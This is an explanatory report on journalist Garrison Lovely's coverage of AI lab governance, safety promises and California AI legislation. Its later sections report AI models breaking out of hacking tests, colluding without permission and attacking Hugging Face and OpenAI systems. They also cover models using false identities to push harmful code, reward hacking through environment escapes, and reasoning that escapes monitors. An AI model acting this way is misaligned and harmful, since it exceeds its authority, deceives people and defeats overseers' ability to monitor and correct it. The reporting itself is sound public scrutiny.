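# Garrison Lovely's reporting on AI lab power, lobbying and safety legislation

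## Who Garrison Lovely is and how he came to cover AI

Garrison Lovely is an American freelance journalist in Brooklyn who reports on who controls the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence, whether they keep their safety promises, and how they deal with lawmakers. He writes the newsletter Obsolete, on what he calls the political economy of AI, and published a book of the same name in September 2026. His articles on AI have appeared in The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, MIT Technology Review, TIME and The Guardian, as well as the left-wing magazines Jacobin and The Nation. Lovely is a socialist with long-standing ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on AI risk. This unusual combination explains much about what he looks for in the AI industry, and it also gives critics a reason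 to question his independence.

### From McKinsey to AI

Lovely first became known for writing about his former employer, the consultancy McKinsey & Company. In the summer of 2015, at 21, he was an intern there on a team trying to reduce violence at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex. He also worked on the firm's business with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. He first attacked the firm anonymously, in Current Affairs' *McKinsey & Company* (2019), then told the story under his own name in *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (2023), a cover story in The Nation. He told Jacobin (2023) that he had been troubled by, among other things, "the continued creep of markets into all parts of life". The conservative National Review (2023) ran a reply that granted some of his points about McKinsey but argued that left-wing criticism of the firm tends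 to fall short.

Lovely had been interested in AI since college, but he had no inside view of the field and has no technical background, and when ChatGPT made the subject fashionable he left it to others. He told Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, what changed his mind in Robinson's *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*. He thought too much of the journalism either rehashed company press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand, and he hoped to do a bit better. The main result was a 9,000-word cover story for Jacobin in January 2024. It took five months and conversations with three dozen people, and in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* he called it the most ambitious story of his career.

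Lovely also hosts a podcast, *The Most Interesting People I Know*, whose guests come mainly from effective altruism and the left. Its main AI episode, number 35, ended a hiatus in May 2024. In that episode, Lovely (2024) interviews Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. By then Lovely had been writing the newsletter for some months. He was later reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Omidyar Network's *Garrison Lovely* gives his beat as the intersection of AI risk, economics and geopolitics.

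### The terms of the debate

In this report, an AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The labs' stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Lovely takes this definition literally, to mean that a company that achieved AGI could replace most workers. Superintelligence, the step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

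Two communities criticise this project, and they have often disliked each other. People in AI safety worry most about catastrophe, above all that humans might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. People in AI ethics study harms that already occur, such as biased algorithms in courts and banks, surveillance, and the mistreatment of workers. The two groups differ partly because they expect AI to develop differently. Researchers who think current systems are brittle and oversold fear that institutions will trust them too much, while those who think AI will soon outstrip people worry more about controlling it.

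### "Can Humanity Survive AI?"

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) describes three camps, the first two of which are these communities. The third is the boosters, who agree with the safety camp that AGI is possible but expect it to bring abundance, and who fear regulation more than the technology. The best known of them is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has written that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and is a form of murder. Some go further than Andreessen, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), who told Lovely that intelligence could carry on without "meat humans". Bengio responded that the law should forbid building self-interested systems that could overpower humanity.

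The case for taking extinction seriously starts with a lab building a system that matches human scientists at research. Each copy would earn far more than it cost to run, so companies would run them in enormous numbers. Some copies would work on AI itself, so the next generation would arrive faster and be more capable. A system with some other goal may treat people as an obstacle without any malice, as the builders of a dam treat an anthill in the valley. Switching it off would be harder than it sounds, because by then the system would be about the most valuable thing in existence. Lovely compares the task to unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

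He argues that the chance of this is too large to ignore, not that it will happen. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. The philosopher David Chalmers told him that even a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI would be worth worrying about. Such surveys record what experts believe, which is weaker than evidence that they are right, and Bengio guessed that only about 5 per cent of the field paid any attention to the question. Two sceptics, the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Lovely that they saw no convincing sign of AI systems becoming more autonomous. That objection was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer holds. By August 2026 Lovely was writing about hacking agents that the British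 government's AI Security Institute had lost control of.

Lovely gives two reasons why the left in particular should care about AI. The first is tactical. Politicians had begun to take AI seriously, and if "certain techies" were the only people willing to say that its abilities were growing fast, politicians would listen to them. Socialists who dismissed the subject were giving up their chance to influence those politicians. The second reason would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Somebody has to decide what a very capable system should value, and at present private companies are making that choice, which Lovely likens to writing the constitution of a new country.

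The most distinctive part of the essay is the link to capitalism, which it explains through competition. Lovely told Robinson that powerful systems that act on their own are profitable to build, while safety takes money and time. A company that pauses for safety therefore loses ground to one that does not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, doubts that intentions matter much under such pressure. Lovely's example is Google, which declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff, one of whom called Bard a pathological liar. He adds that corporations put more than $600 billion into AI between 2020 and 2022, while by one estimate from September 2022 there were 400 full-time safety researchers.

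The Bard episode is good evidence that rivalry makes companies hasty, but much weaker evidence that a company would knowingly release something that might kill its customers. For that claim, Lovely has to rely on sources inside the industry. A senior person at one lab told him that voluntary safety commitments work well enough until a company gets close to human-level AI, when the incentive to be first becomes too strong.

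The essay ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". Lovely qualified this in the later interview, saying that capitalist competition had driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, which was even scarier between states. If that is right, public ownership alone would not remove the danger, since a socialist government in an arms race would face much the same pressure. The socialist analysis does contribute a question about distribution, which Lovely raised in a radio interview, This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?*. If machines do most of the work, there will be fewer jobs and more production, and who gets the surplus will have to be decided politically.

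### Could the two communities work together?

Lovely thinks that AI safety and ethics advocates are natural allies because they face the same opponent. He sees a conflict between trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable and civil society groups that want it to reflect values that routinely clash with profit. Safety and ethics advocates already share some demands. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, and GovAI, a safety think tank, both want stronger protection for whistleblowers. Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in AI, supports the campaign against killer robots, which safety advocates took up years ago. Bengio, who has worked on both sets of problems, told Lovely that the choice between them is a false one.

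The essay explains why the alliance had not happened. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies flawed and discriminatory models, told Lovely that much of the animosity comes from a gap in money and power, which lets the safety side push its agenda more directly. The two sides also had a personal history. When CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, why he had not backed Gebru against Google, he replied that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. The two sides wanted different laws as well. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety tests only for models that were probably larger than any trained by then. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung of GovAI would have liked some rules for existing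 models but thought that regulating systems nobody had built yet was far easier politically.

Myers West had a more basic objection, that talk of existential risk is a play to take "all the air out of the room" so that nothing is done about AI now. Raji makes the milder claim that if the tech giants must be the villain, they would prefer an abstract and distant story. Lovely finds Raji's claim plausible but rejects Myers West's. He notes that nearly 700 people, most of them academics, signed the 2023 statement that ranked AI extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that the signatories included nobody from Amazon or Apple and no Meta executive. This is a decent argument about Big Tech but a weak one about the labs, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading labs did sign. Lovely later conceded to Robinson that there was "some truth" in the charge of hype and that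 people had used the extinction story that way in specific cases.

Editors on the left were more receptive than Lovely might have expected. Robinson wrote in Current Affairs in 2024 that he had believed most claims about AI's power to disrupt society were hype, but that using the tools had changed his mind. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to effective altruism, quoted both Robinson and Lovely's Jacobin essay in Astral Codex Ten after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Alexander took them as signs that socialists were becoming possible allies, and thought the bill had helped by showing that people worried about AI doom would fight Big Tech. He was cautious about reading too much into the essay, since Lovely was already on his side. Jacobin has since published another essay by Lovely, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which ties managing the risks to confronting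 the industry's concentrated power.

### Funding and independence

Alexander gave his caution in a footnote, where he called Lovely an effective altruist and "one of our few really committed socialists". He added that they had clashed over socialism but that he was grateful to have Lovely as an ally. Lovely disclosed his ties to effective altruism in the Jacobin essay. He wrote that he had come across the movement in 2017, had since given 10 to 20 per cent of his income to charities for global health and against factory farming, and had volunteered as a local organiser. He had also received a one-off grant from EA Funds, one of the movement's grantmakers, for work at New York Focus, a non-profit that covers state politics. EA Funds received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the largest funder of AI safety groups. Lovely said he was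 at first wary of the movement's AI wing because the problem was so uncertain and so much avoidable suffering already existed.

The later funding is more relevant. According to a notice on Obsolete, a grant from JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pays for part of the work, and the newsletter keeps "complete editorial independence". The notice doesn't include the grant's amount or date. An earlier version of the same page had no funding notice, possibly only because the grant had not yet arrived.

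This kind of funding is at the centre of a wider dispute. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations and traces over $1 billion of their funding to a few donors close to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extended this charge to the Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and TIME and pays their salaries with money from similar donors.

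Open Philanthropy answered Sacks that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears that the billionaires pay to publicise. This is a problem for Sacks's theory, which depends on the donors having created the public mood. Open Philanthropy also once gave $30 million to OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with a plot against the industry.

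Lovely had given his own answer before the slogan appeared, through disclosure and a comparison of spending. In the Jacobin essay, he compared the $144 million that went to AI safety start-ups and non-profits in 2022 with the roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in a single quarter of 2023, and with the hundreds of billions invested in the industry. The categories do not match, since much of the safety money pays for research and much of the investment buys computers. The comparison still shows that the industry has more to spend, but it cannot show whether a grant affects what a reporter writes.

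Tarbell says a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its fellows' work. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, replied that a funder has already used its influence by the time it has picked its fellows. His point also applies to Lovely's newsletter. Lovely was worried about AI before an AI safety fund gave him money, so the fund doesn't need to edit him. The grant more likely lets him publish more of what he already thought. His opinions are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the danger is real. This doesn't apply to a leaked document or a corporate filing, which a reader can check without trusting him.

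## Who controls the AI labs and whether they keep their safety promises

Most of Lovely's reporting on the labs is about OpenAI. Much of it draws on court rulings, corporate filings and the company's own published policies. For about a year, until October 2025, he covered OpenAI's attempt to escape the control of the nonprofit that founded it.

### What the nonprofit controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise the billions of dollars needed to train large models. The nonprofit's board kept ultimate control of this business, and its directors owed their legal duty to humanity, not to shareholders. OpenAI also capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest.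 According to ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, OpenAI told investors in their agreements to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The most famous use of power by OpenAI's board failed. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Altman soon returned with the help of Microsoft and a revolt by employees, who risked losing a chance to sell billions of dollars in shares. In Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, Lovely cites a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, including a claim that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

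The episode reminded investors that the board did not work for them, and they reportedly began to demand a more normal company. The investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI had not converted within two years.

### The fight over the conversion

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $44 million, sued to stop the conversion. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it before trial. Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the 16-page ruling was bad news for OpenAI, though most headlines called it a defeat for Musk. The judge doubted that Musk had standing, the right to bring the case. He had no contract making his gift conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, and emails showed that he had known about and supported a for-profit arm. She called the question a toss-up, but said that if Musk's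 gift had created a trust with that condition, she would see nothing unfair in an order preserving OpenAI's structure. She repeatedly noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware did have standing.

Michael Dorff, who directs an institute for business law at UCLA, told Lovely that the ruling was "a big win for Musk". A legal analyst in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) read it similarly. Both were wrong about Musk's prospects. By late May 2026, a California jury had unanimously found for OpenAI after less than two hours of deliberation, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just lost his OpenAI lawsuit*. However, the jury only had to decide whether Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, as The Deep Dive's *What Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Loss Really Means* explains. The trial therefore didn't settle whether the conversion betrayed OpenAI's charitable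 purpose.

That purpose was the main subject of Lovely's April 2025 article. Much of the public argument was about how much the for-profit should pay the nonprofit for giving up control. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that this was the wrong question. The employee compared the situation to a nonprofit with a mission to make nuclear technology benefit humanity owning a controlling stake in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked how much it should sell that stake for. Dorff agreed that no amount of money would serve the mission better than control of the leading AI company. He also said the law normally lets a charity change its purpose only when the old one is defunct, as when the March of Dimes had to find new work after the defeat of polio.

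Lovely also investigated the directors who would approve the deal. He found that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI called independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, the chair, had founded one of OpenAI's customers, though he had promised to step aside from decisions where he had a conflict. These findings, drawn from securities filings, news reports and a business database, show that the directors had something to gain from OpenAI's growth, but not that this swayed their votes.

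Opposition was growing among OpenAI's former staff, twelve of whom filed an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a court, in support of Musk's challenge. They said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who wanted to build AI for humanity's benefit. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called the company's charter a "smokescreen". Later that month, an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain went to the two attorneys general. Its backers included Nobel laureates and former employees, according to Lovely's *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*. According to ProMarket (2025), the letter warned that the plan would remove the safeguards on OpenAI's original purpose and said that the company had never explained how restructuring would advance that purpose.

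On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported that day in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Lovely was sceptical, and correctly predicted that the profit caps would disappear anyway.

### What the attorneys general got

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the conditions. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can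 halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director also had to be off that board.

The California Attorney General (2025) added requirements for a majority of independent directors, annual public reports on the mission and regular meetings with state officials. But under the signed memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. OpenAI must warn the state 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control.

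In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Lovely called these terms "modest but meaningful". Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the open letter, welcomed the safety rules but pointed out that the two boards were identical apart from Kolter. The nonprofit's directors would therefore be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Markov thought the result was better than he had expected because the nonprofit's directors still have a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

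The financial terms are harder to defend. The nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the caps for 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, plus more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold in 15 years. As an extreme case, Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the economic value of AGI to put OpenAI's possible worth at $30.9 trillion. Nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps, while a 26 per cent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before the extra shares. If OpenAI is only a very successful company, the caps might never have applied and the nonprofit may well be better off with ordinary shares.

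OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than anyone had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Altman said the profit caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Taylor said the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". In a letter to California's attorney general that Lovely uncovered, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the open letter, replied that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money hardly hinders fundraising.

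Lovely infers that investors fought OpenAI's profit caps because they now saw a real chance of reaching them. That is plausible, but investors may also have disliked a structure that was hard to value and a board that could fire the chief executive without consulting them. He reports that his experts agreed OpenAI should have had to prove that its restructuring advanced its mission. He concluded from the attorneys general's decision not to sue that the legal question had always been political. He may be right, though most of the experts he quotes were critics of the plan.

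Musk's defeat leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside check on OpenAI, and they can go to court if it breaks its conditions. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the company had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The edit is telling, but it does not release OpenAI from the conditions.

### A promise compared with a release

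Lovely checks labs' safety promises by comparing what a lab published with what it later did. The clearest example is Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which came out in May 2025 on the day Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. Under this policy the company tests each model for dangerous abilities and applies stricter safeguards as the danger grows. It ranks the safeguards in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The original policy defined levels 2 and 3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Such a promise is useful because a company that already has a dangerous model when it decides what counts as more dangerous will be choosing the rules with a product ready to sell.

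Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3 protections, because tests suggested that it might help novices build biological weapons. Yet Lovely found no public definition of ASL-4 in the latest version of the policy, updated eight days earlier. When he asked about this, a spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but maintained that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that these were still missing.

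He also had to correct the impression that the company had hidden the change. Anthropic's main list of revisions did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that the old promise might not yet have applied, because Opus 4 had not definitely reached level 3. Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections and was applying them as a precaution.

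Anthropic made a specific promise, replaced it, and released Opus 4 seven months later under the new version. That can fairly be called backpedalling, but not a breach of the policy in force at the time. Lovely himself wrote that the company appeared to be following through on most of its commitments. His larger complaint is that Anthropic wrote the policy, judges its own compliance and can change the terms. The spokesperson answered that the board must approve any changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. Lovely pointed out that the trust was behind schedule. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but six months later Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all.

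### Departures, and the other labs

Lovely has also tracked departures from OpenAI. By April 2025 the company had lost co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, head of safety systems Lilian Weng, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on controlling superintelligence. That team no longer existed, and neither did Miles Brundage's team preparing for AGI. Lovely then reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had quietly stepped down as head of the team on catastrophic risks, less than nine months after OpenAI had reassigned the previous head. OpenAI said it had consolidated safety governance under a single advisory group.

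Departures like these are ambiguous evidence because people leave for many reasons, and Candela stayed at the company to work on healthcare. A resignation is stronger evidence when the person explains it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying of his employer and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best.

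Lovely reported other lapses in 2025 more briefly. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and its Deep Research tool without promised safety reports, and Google DeepMind took weeks to publish one for its flagship model. He has written much less about xAI and Meta, and no headline in the list of his posts from October 2025 to September 2026 names either company. His reporting therefore mostly covers the two companies that have made the most elaborate promises. xAI is still a relevant precedent because it gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, as Quartz noted in 2025.

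### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a very difficult test of hacking skills, with the usual safeguards reduced, and went looking for answers elsewhere. No one told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. Copies of that model communicated without permission, divided up the work and broke into OpenAI's own systems.

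OpenAI missed warnings before its models got into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. A security alert followed on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that it should have acted earlier. It had automatic monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and delayed its next model, Astra. Its account of the incident doesn't mention the nonprofit's safety committee, so it is unclear whether the committee, which the attorneys general had fought to protect, played any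 part.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had attacked real systems during testing. The British government's AI Security Institute then reported that it had lost control of models too. Lovely writes in Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* that the institute ran one hacking test 122 times and found unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the worst case, Mythos used false identities to try to persuade a real software developer to accept harmful code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

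Lovely praised the institute for publishing a 35-page report within a week. He contrasted the report with OpenAI's first disclosure, which he thought read partly as an advertisement for its models' abilities. The comparison was fair on 5 August, but OpenAI published a full technical report three weeks later.

The most useful part of the post is his explanation of why this kept happening. Companies now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which makes the models more capable but also rewards cheating that works. Once a model is good enough at hacking, cheating can mean breaking into someone else's computers. He cited an estimate by the researcher Tim Hua that an earlier Mythos model had broken out of its training environment about 10,000 times and had probably earned rewards for it. Hua extrapolated that number from public data, so it is rough. But OpenAI later found that its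 own models had received rewards after exploiting their environment, and that such behaviour became more common during training, which supports his explanation.

Training was only part of the cause. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the attack a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity. He thinks that cheaper, openly available models could do much the same, so pausing research or limiting access is futile. If he is right, even a lab that kept all its safety promises would provide limited protection.

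### Astra

Lovely's angriest post came on 2 September 2026, after The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). Ordinary reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which people and monitoring software can read. Astra uses recurrent depth, in which part of the network processes the same material several times before it produces any text. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that those extra passes are a kind of reasoning that leaves no text for people to read.

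Lovely wrote in Obsolete that the industry's voluntary restraint had failed in many ways but had mostly kept companies away from tempting and dangerous training methods. He compared what OpenAI had reportedly done to cloning humans. He also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who wrote that it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

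OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka also questioned whether the design hides reasoning at all. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the method and take it further. The argument about precedent is better than the cloning comparison because it holds even if Pachocki is right about Astra.

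Some of the post goes beyond the evidence. Lovely wrote that "a swarm of Astra and other agents" had taken over a cluster of OpenAI's research servers, but Axios, summarising OpenAI's technical report, describes a separate test in which a model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access. Lovely's claim that rogue agents had operated inside OpenAI for months is better supported, since the company's timeline runs from mid-May to 19 July. He reports that OpenAI did not let the outside investigators examine the takeover of its servers.

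His account of the motive is an inference. He wrote that it was "probably not an accident" that this happened after OpenAI fell behind Anthropic, but he cites no document or source inside the company. Kahn offers a more ordinary explanation. Studies have found that the technique can cut computing needs by 50 to 90 per cent, and customers were complaining about the cost of AI. That is also commercial pressure, but it would apply even to a company with no rival ahead of it.

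Four days after Lovely's post, Pachocki (2026) conceded part of the underlying worry in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He attributed this to growing capability, which makes models better at controlling what they write and at solving problems without writing anything down. He said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted the labs' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce.

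## How AI companies fight or shape safety laws

Pachocki asked for mandatory standards two years after his company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that was the first serious American attempt to write such standards. In his coverage of the bill and in much of his political writing since, Lovely compares what the heads of the labs say about the dangers of AI with what their companies do when legislators try to address those dangers.

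### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, aimed the bill at models more powerful than any that existed in 2024. It covered only models whose training used at least $100 million in computing power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut it down in an emergency. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) explains that a company could owe damages and further penalties if its model caused a disaster and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards.

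In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation, Lovely (2024) reported that none of the major AI companies supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it openly. OpenAI joined them in August, telling Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argued that Washington was already dealing with AI safety. Lovely pointed out that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation and to reverse President Biden's executive order, the source of the standards TechNet wanted everyone to wait for. Wiener told Lovely that when he wrote California's net neutrality law, telecoms companies had also argued for federal action while making it impossible for Congress to act.

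Lovely's harshest criticism was of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he accused of lying about the bill. The firm said developers would have to certify that their models could not be used to cause harm, but the bill said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The firm claimed to be defending "little tech", although the bill would apply to a start-up only if it spent $100 million on a single model. It also said the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Wiener replied that he had never intended the rule to cover such models, and he amended the bill to make that clear. The amendment suggests that the first draft was ambiguous, so early critics were not necessarily lying about this, though repeating the claim after the amendment is harder to excuse.

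The think tank Brookings independently reached much the same conclusion. It listed four significant misrepresentations by opponents, concerning the confidence threshold, the shutdown rule, the bill's scope and the meaning of perjury. Critics had described the perjury language as a threat to jail founders over paperwork. But Brookings also found genuine disagreements and flaws. Under the May version, one developer could keep altering another's model without taking over liability for it. Other opponents, according to Fortune (2024), thought the language was too vague and objected to regulating models instead of their uses. Lovely's article deals with the bad arguments much better than it deals with these flaws and objections.

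Anthropic took a middle position, offering to support the bill if legislators replaced enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards and let companies design their own safety plans. Safety groups had expected it to welcome more oversight, and a researcher at a top company told Lovely that safety colleagues were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". The August amendments gave Anthropic most of what it wanted. They let the state attorney general seek penalties only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, weakened "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and removed a proposed new regulator. Lovely thought the change to enforcement sounded worse than it was, because lawyers would still scare most companies into complying. *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Campus Technology, 2024) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario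 Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His message, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full on thezvi, gave two main reasons. A law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. Mowshowitz didn't believe the first reason, because Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers and would surely have been less likely to sign a bill that covered them.

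In an October 2024 opinion piece for The Guardian, Lovely attributed Newsom's veto of the bill to money and connections. Andreessen Horowitz had hired lobbyists close to Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked for a veto in a letter that a partner at the firm was the first to publish, and the top three signatories had together taken more than $4 million from the industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, had attacked the bill in Fortune without disclosing that the firm backed her start-up. Lovely thought the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was probably decisive. Her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in four technology companies. Her spokesperson responded that she owned no stocks herself and had no part in the transactions.

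This evidence shows that the opponents had interests at stake and good access to the governor, but it doesn't show why he acted. Politicians who represent Silicon Valley will receive technology money whatever they think of a bill. Lovely has stronger evidence that the bill was popular. About two-thirds of each chamber voted for it, and six statewide polls found majorities in favour. Groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run all six, but when one pollster worked with an opponent to test the arguments against it, 62 per cent of Californians still supported it.

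### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose something better. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Lovely was busy with his book that autumn and covered the new law mainly in short posts on Bluesky, where he called it a "pared down redux" of SB 1047.

SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, but EPIC, a privacy group, notes that it lacks several of SB 1047's testing and safety requirements. Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. Late bargaining weakened SB 53 further. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to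 $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and companies could keep risk assessments of their internal models from the public.

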